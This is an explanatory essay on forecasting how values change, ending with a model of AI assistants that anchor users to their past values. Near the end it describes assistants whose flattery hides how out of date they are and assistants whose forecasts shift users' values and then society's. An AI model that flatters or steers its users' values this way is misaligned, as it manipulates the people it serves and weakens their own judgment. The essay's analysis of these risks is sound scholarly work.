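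Modelling preference change works best when generations already differ and people mostly keep the values they grew up with. Suppose 30% of the old and 60% of the young put free speech ahead of low prices. As the young replace the old, the overall share will rise towards 60%, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing what made the young different. The speed of the change is harder to predict. For example, East and West German views of the state have converged more slowly than researchers first expected.

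People also seem to be poor at predicting their own preferences. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personality, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. People typically reported more change than those ten years younger predicted. In a smaller study, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago today.

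Critics object that most of these comparisons are between different people, and that those looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked the personality results against a survey that had tested one group of people twice, about a decade apart, and the changes people remembered were close to those it had recorded. They had no such check for values or tastes. Another objection is that predicting no change can be sensible. If a woman has a 30% chance of still liking her favourite band best in ten years, and no other band has more than a 5% chance of replacing it, "the same band" is her best answer, although she will probably be wrong. The ticket prices are harder to explain this way, since someone who expected her taste to change should offer less for the future concert.

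### When a policy changes the pattern

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why patterns in past data can mislead governments about the effects of new policies. For example, a shop that sells three times as many coats as usual during a surprise sale can't expect to triple its sales every time if it announces a sale each month, because customers will wait for the next one. Following Lucas, economists tried to predict how people would respond to a policy from things that the policy does not change, above all people's preferences.

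Bowles and Polanía Reyes extend the Lucas critique to preferences. If policies change preferences, Lucas's remedy can't treat them as fixed. In one experiment they review, Swiss students contributed to a shared project under a scheme that rewarded contributions. After the scheme ended, they gave 26% less than students who had never experienced it. In another, bicycle couriers played a game unrelated to their jobs. Those whose employers paid them by performance were 12–15% more likely to betray a partner who had cooperated. The students' preferences may not have changed, since they may only have learned to expect less from one another. Either way, a forecaster who had measured cooperation before the scheme would have overestimated it afterwards. To apply Lucas's remedy, she would need a stable rule for how policies change preferences.

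A forecast can also change what it predicts, which computer scientists call performative prediction. For example, if forecasting that a share p of people will want something makes the actual share equal 0.2 + 0.5p, only a forecast of 40% comes true.

Some situations have many such fixed points. In the earlier example of an assistant whose long answers changed its user's taste, any answer length would have persisted once the user preferred it and the assistant estimated that she did.

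### Forecasting the values of 2000

In 1965–66, philosophers, economists and sociologists met at the University of Pittsburgh to study how technology might change American values by 2000. Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher published the results in 1969, and Reason's early review, *Values and the Future*, describes the methods. The researchers used a questionnaire, a role-playing game and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's answers. In the game, two teams decided how much to spend on speeding up 20 technologies, including household robots and weather control. One team aimed to maximise national income and the other to enhance freedom, but they chose similar plans. The reviewer attributed this to the teams' similar backgrounds at places such as IBM and RAND.

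Other participants judged the resulting worlds while pretending to be people living in 2000, such as teenagers, housewives or the poor. They had only the values of the 1960s to draw on, so using this part of the game to forecast the values of 2000 was nearly circular.

Rescher expected humanitarianism, internationalism, social welfare, public service and aesthetic values to gain importance, and patriotism, self-reliance, property rights and faith in progress to lose it. Some of the technologies on the list, such as effective contraception and fast communications, were common by 2000, but fusion power and weather control were not. The forecasts of values are much harder to score because they came with no probabilities and no way to measure the changes. In Gallup's polls, approval of marriage between black and white Americans rose from 20% in 1968 to 64% in 1997, which fits the forecast of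 wider humanitarian concern. But 87% of Americans still said in early 2001 that they were extremely or very proud of their nationality, and Congress had ended the federal guarantee of cash welfare in 1996. Alvin Toffler, who wrote the book's introduction, predicted that "value-impact forecasters" would become indispensable to companies and governments, but no such profession has emerged.

Rescher's explanation of why values change has held up better than his list. He reasoned that people spend time, money or effort on the values they hold, so they may invest more or less in a value when the burdens or benefits of holding it change. Nickel (2025) returned to this account more than five decades later in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*. Forecasters can use it to infer a likely direction of change, but not its size.

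Rescher also wanted to influence the values he was forecasting. Two years before the book, *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000* (Rescher, 1967) discussed value changes that future policymakers would have to bring about. He thought the greatest gap in knowledge was how to pass on socially useful values as the institutions that had taught them declined.

### Mapping values without probabilities

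In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher gives up precise prediction and proposes a systematic study of the values future societies might hold. A society's values can change when people start or stop treating something as good, widen or narrow the circle of those who count morally, or rank goods and people differently. Danaher would look for the causes of such changes in history, psychology experiments and comparisons between cultures. These comparisons could include places that already live with technologies that may spread, such as Japan, where people accept robots more readily than people in most Western societies do.

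Danaher also sketches his own map of possible future values, which he calls informed speculation. The historian Ian Morris argued that the way a society obtains energy influences its values. For example, farming societies depended on heavy manual labour and came to justify inequality that foragers would not have accepted. Danaher thinks values in the next decades will depend more on whether societies rely on the intelligence of individuals, groups or machines. He draws these as the corners of a triangle, each favouring different values, with real societies lying somewhere inside.

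Danaher considers the objection that such forecasts could be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. For example, a forecast of a society without privacy can help supporters argue for changing the law or help opponents organise against it. He replies that every forecast about human affairs has this problem. Mapping several possible futures reduces the problem only if people don't treat one of them as inevitable.

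A more basic objection is that our descendants' values will be either like ours or impossible to predict. *Predicting what future people value* answers that values have changed throughout history and that we have no good reason to think they will stop changing now. It also argues that the subject is tractable, citing earlier work by writers such as Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom. They suggested that competition, such as a race to settle space, could favour values that help their holders expand, at the expense of compassionate ones. In the comments on the post, its author concedes that this work has not yet produced successful predictions.

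The number of possible value systems is enormous. Danaher gives the example of a world whose only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, proposes that a realistic possibility must fit what we already know and have some positive evidence behind it, such as a mechanism that could bring it about or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching world fails this test because nothing suggests how it would come about. A widespread preference for AI companions over human ones would qualify, since trials have found that weeks of use increase interest in AI companionship.

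Hopster thinks Danaher relies too much on philosophers' existing lists of goods. What people treat as a moral issue changes over time. Sustainability became a widely shared value only in the late twentieth century, and the English have largely stopped treating birth outside marriage as a moral matter. Hopster therefore suggests starting from the problems societies will face and asking which practices they may come to treat as moral issues, or stop treating as moral issues.

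Hopster also borrows from climate scientists, who sometimes describe a plausible disaster in detail without assigning it a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged a collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century highly unlikely, but planners may still want to prepare for it because the harm would be great. Similarly, he advises designers to look first for value changes that would make their product harmful, check which are realistic, and make the product adaptable.

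This advice is useful when adapting a design is cheap, but designers need some idea of the odds when it is expensive. Spending an extra £1 million on an adaptable design that would avoid a £50 million loss is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is above 2%. Calling a possibility realistic is a rough judgment about its probability, and leaving out the number makes that judgment harder to check.

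### What AI forecasters' scores show

AI systems have become much better at forecasting, at least over short horizons. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

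The questions in Wilson's comparison resolved within months, so forecasters could learn from hundreds of results. Values change over decades, and large repeated surveys of values go back only about fifty years, which gives at most two separate 25-year periods. Researchers can't fairly test today's models by asking them to forecast the values of 2000 from those of 1970, because the models' training data include what happened. A better test would use a model trained only on text from before 1970, though it still wouldn't show how well the model could forecast values in a society full of AI assistants.

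### A society in which everyone has an assistant

Tomašev and colleagues model such a society. Their model has three main quantities, each of which is a list of numbers. V is a person's values, M is her assistant's stored picture of them, and E is the set of values that works best in current social conditions. At each step,

V(t+1) = V(t) + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(N − V) + noise

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ(V − M)

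Here N is the average of her neighbours' values, w and s set how strongly her circumstances and her neighbours influence her, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures how strongly the assistant pulls its user towards M, an average of her past values.

Suppose E moves at a steady speed v and everyone's best values are the same. On average, the neighbours' pulls then cancel out. Eventually V and M move at speed v too. M moves by λ(V − M) at each step, so it must trail V by v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls its user back by αv/λ at each step, and to keep moving at speed v she has to be far enough behind E for its pull to make up the difference:

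lag = v(1 + α/λ) / w

By default, α and λ are 0.1 and w is 0.05. The first row of the table shows what would happen if the assistant had no pull.

| Alignment strength (α) | Steps by which values trail E | Steps to close half the remaining gap after a sudden change | Speed of social change if institutions follow the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 32 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 89 | 1/7 |

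The user may not notice the lag. M, the assistant's picture of her, trails her values by 10 steps in all three rows, because that gap depends on λ and not on α. In the model, people use their assistant less when M is out of date, but a stronger pull doesn't widen the gap. Someone whose values are 120 steps behind her society therefore trusts her assistant as much as someone whose values are 40 steps behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap and show that flattery would make it harder to escape by hiding how out of date M is.

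They also ran simulations with 1,000 users and assistants. Recovery from sudden social change was slowest when α was high and λ was low. In one run, people with an α of 0.5 still seemed trapped in their old values 120 steps after a large change. However, Tomašev and colleagues prove that in the basic model any such gap eventually closes if conditions then stay the same. At the default settings, about 37% of the gap would remain after 120 steps. Lock-in here means a long delay after a single change, or a permanent lag when conditions keep changing.

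Institutions can turn this individual lag into a society-wide one. In an extension of the model, outside pressure, such as new technology, moves E, but E is also pulled towards the public's average values. The last column of the table gives the speed of change as a fraction of what outside pressure alone would cause, assuming a pull of 0.05. Assistants slow change in people's values, which slows change in institutions, so the whole society changes more slowly. Even when α is 0.5, people are then behind E by at most the distance that outside pressure alone would move it in about 17 steps, so a survey of how well people fit their society would miss most of the effect.

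Assistants can also make groups more alike. Suppose conditions favour values of +1 for one group and −1 for another, and developers train every assistant on the same principles, which lie at 0. If M moves towards those principles as fast as it moves towards the user, each group ends up halfway to 0 at the default settings, even if the two groups never meet.

### What the model assumes

None of these settings comes from data on real users. A step has no fixed length, so a lag of 120 steps could mean four months or a century. In the model, everyone also has an assistant and no one is born or dies, although much change in values comes from younger generations replacing older ones.

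The main result depends heavily on what the assistant is allowed to do. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any constant α above zero leaves people further behind a steadily changing society, but in their basic model the assistant affects its user's values only by pulling them towards the past. A good assistant could also help the user understand her circumstances, which would raise w. At the default settings, doubling w would cancel the extra lag. An assistant could also increase the lag. In another extension, users see society partly through M, and if they do so to an equal degree, the lag rises from 40 steps to 90.

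Existing experiments don't establish which effect is larger, since their results conflict even on whether AI systems entrench people's opinions. Researchers could test for anchoring more directly by giving half of a group an assistant that remembers them and the other half the same assistant without a memory. If the first half's values changed less over a year than the second half's, α would be above zero.

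The model also assumes that values should move towards E. If a society begins to persecute a minority, the model classifies people who keep their old values as maladapted, and an assistant that helps them keep those values as harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a strong pull towards past values might protect people from some harmful changes.

### Forecasts that assistants act on

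Despite these limits, the model shows why a forecast of values must account for what AI will do. Suppose a forecaster studies the years before assistants and finds that values trail social conditions by 20 steps. If everyone then gets an assistant with an α of 0.5, the lag will become 120 steps. The forecaster may have measured the effects of circumstances and neighbours perfectly, but the 20-step lag held only while α was zero. This is Bowles and Polanía Reyes's version of the Lucas critique, with developers as the policymakers.

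An assistant that learns its user's values also needs a forecast. Being 10 steps out of date matters little when it orders her lunch but a good deal when it helps her choose a career. The remedy proposed by Tomašev and colleagues depends on a forecast too. They suggest that an assistant should weaken its pull and update M faster when its user's values are far from E. The assistant would therefore have to know E, the values that suit the society she is entering, and they accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs of it.

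If the assistant acts on its forecast, it can also bring about what it predicts. Suppose a woman's values and her social conditions are both at 0, but her assistant wrongly forecasts that her values will reach 0.9 and keeps M at 0.9. At the default settings, her values move to 0.6. Anyone who checked only the forecast's accuracy would find an error of 0.3 and miss the shift of 0.6.

If the assistant then updates M from what she actually values, her values gradually return to 0, because her circumstances haven't changed. But if every assistant makes the same forecast, institutions follow the public and there is no outside pressure, then by the same equations people's values, and then E, move to 0.9. Updating M at that point changes nothing, because everyone now holds the values that the assistants predicted and society rewards them for it.
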